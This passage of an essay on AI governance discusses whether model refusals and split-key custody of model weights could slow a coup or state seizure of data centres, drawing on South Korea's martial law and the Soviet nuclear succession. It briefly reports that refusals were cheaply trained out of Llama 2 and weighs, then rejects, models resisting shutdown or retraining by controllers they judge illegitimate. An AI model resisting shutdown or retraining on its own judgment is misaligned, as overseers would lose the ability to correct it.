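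A model's refusals also last only as long as the training that produced them. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from versions of Meta's Llama 2 model for less than $200. Retraining a frontier model would cost more, but a government that had seized the weights and a data centre could afford it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic's rules tell its models never to resist being shut down. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to stop helping if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, but also asks it not to resist retraining. This restriction is sensible because a model that resisted whenever it thought its controllers were illegitimate would be dangerous if it was wrong.

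Even a temporary refusal by AI to help could matter in a coup. South Korea's martial law lasted about six hours, far less time than engineers would probably need to retrain a frontier model, test it and install it across an army. Forethought also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, so that plotters would have to retrain more than one model. Over several years, refusal offers little protection against a government that holds the weights.

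### When the state has the building

No design on its own can defeat a state that controls the site, employs good engineers and has plenty of time. Such a state could force staff to cooperate, copy weights from running machines, or use the chips to train a new model. The problem is especially serious in the United States, where one government has legal and physical power over the leading companies, most of their employees and much of their computing capacity.

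Custody arrangements can still make seizure slower, easier to notice and less rewarding. If soldiers occupied a data centre, foreign keyholders could refuse to unlock any other copy, and the licensing authority could let the chips' licences run out. Keyholders could also destroy their shares of the key, much as the French staff exploded their device. That would make the encrypted weights useless, but it would not affect a copy that was already running. Keyholders who acted on a false alarm could also destroy a model that had cost billions of dollars.

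Arranging custody to survive a change of regime is most worthwhile where the host country cannot easily replace what it would lose, as in the Gulf. The United States would lose less because its own companies design the chips and build the models, though it would still need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories to make more chips.

### Locking out the wrong government

Foreign keyholders who can stop an authoritarian government from using AI can also stop a legitimate one. Voters might elect a party that promises to end an AI agreement, or to use AI in ways its partners dislike. If the keyholders then refused to cooperate, they would override an election. The US government, which objected to Anthropic's limits on military use, would object even more strongly to a veto held in Tokyo or The Hague.

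Narrowing the veto would reduce this problem. Keyholders could veto copying weights, removing safeguards and installing more capable models, but not everyday use. The rules could also require them to publish their reasons, and a refusal could lapse after a fixed period unless an independent panel upheld it. An elected government would then keep its existing services during a dispute. But so would a government that had just become authoritarian, so a narrower veto makes it harder for keyholders to obstruct an elected government but gives up some protection against an authoritarian one.

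### Choosing the legitimate successor

After a revolution, a coup or the break-up of a country, someone has to decide who takes custody. When the Soviet Union broke up, practical control moved first. *Denuclearization Again?* (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018) recounts that Mikhail Gorbachev resigned on 25 December 1991 and passed his nuclear briefcase to Boris Yeltsin the same day. Less than three weeks later, Russia's foreign ministry asked other governments to treat Russia as the party to all Soviet treaties.

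Nobody disputed Russia's claim to the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council, but Ukraine claimed an equal right to the nuclear weapons on its soil. Ukraine's claim had some basis, since other countries accepted it as a successor to the Soviet Union for conventional forces. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised only states with nuclear weapons and states without them, so it had no category for a country that owned warheads it could not fire. The United States and Russia both wanted a single nuclear successor, and Ukraine gave way under pressure from them. The outcome reflected the interests of the strongest countries at least as much as any legal principle.

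An AI agreement could settle more of this in advance. It might name the body that certifies a transfer of power, such as a constitutional court, and a substitute in case the government has captured that court. While two groups claimed to be the government, keyholders could keep essential services running but give neither side new models or permission to copy weights. That would have worked well enough in South Korea, where the dispute lasted one night. In a longer conflict, the freeze would favour whichever side already held the data centres and give the other side a reason to attack them.
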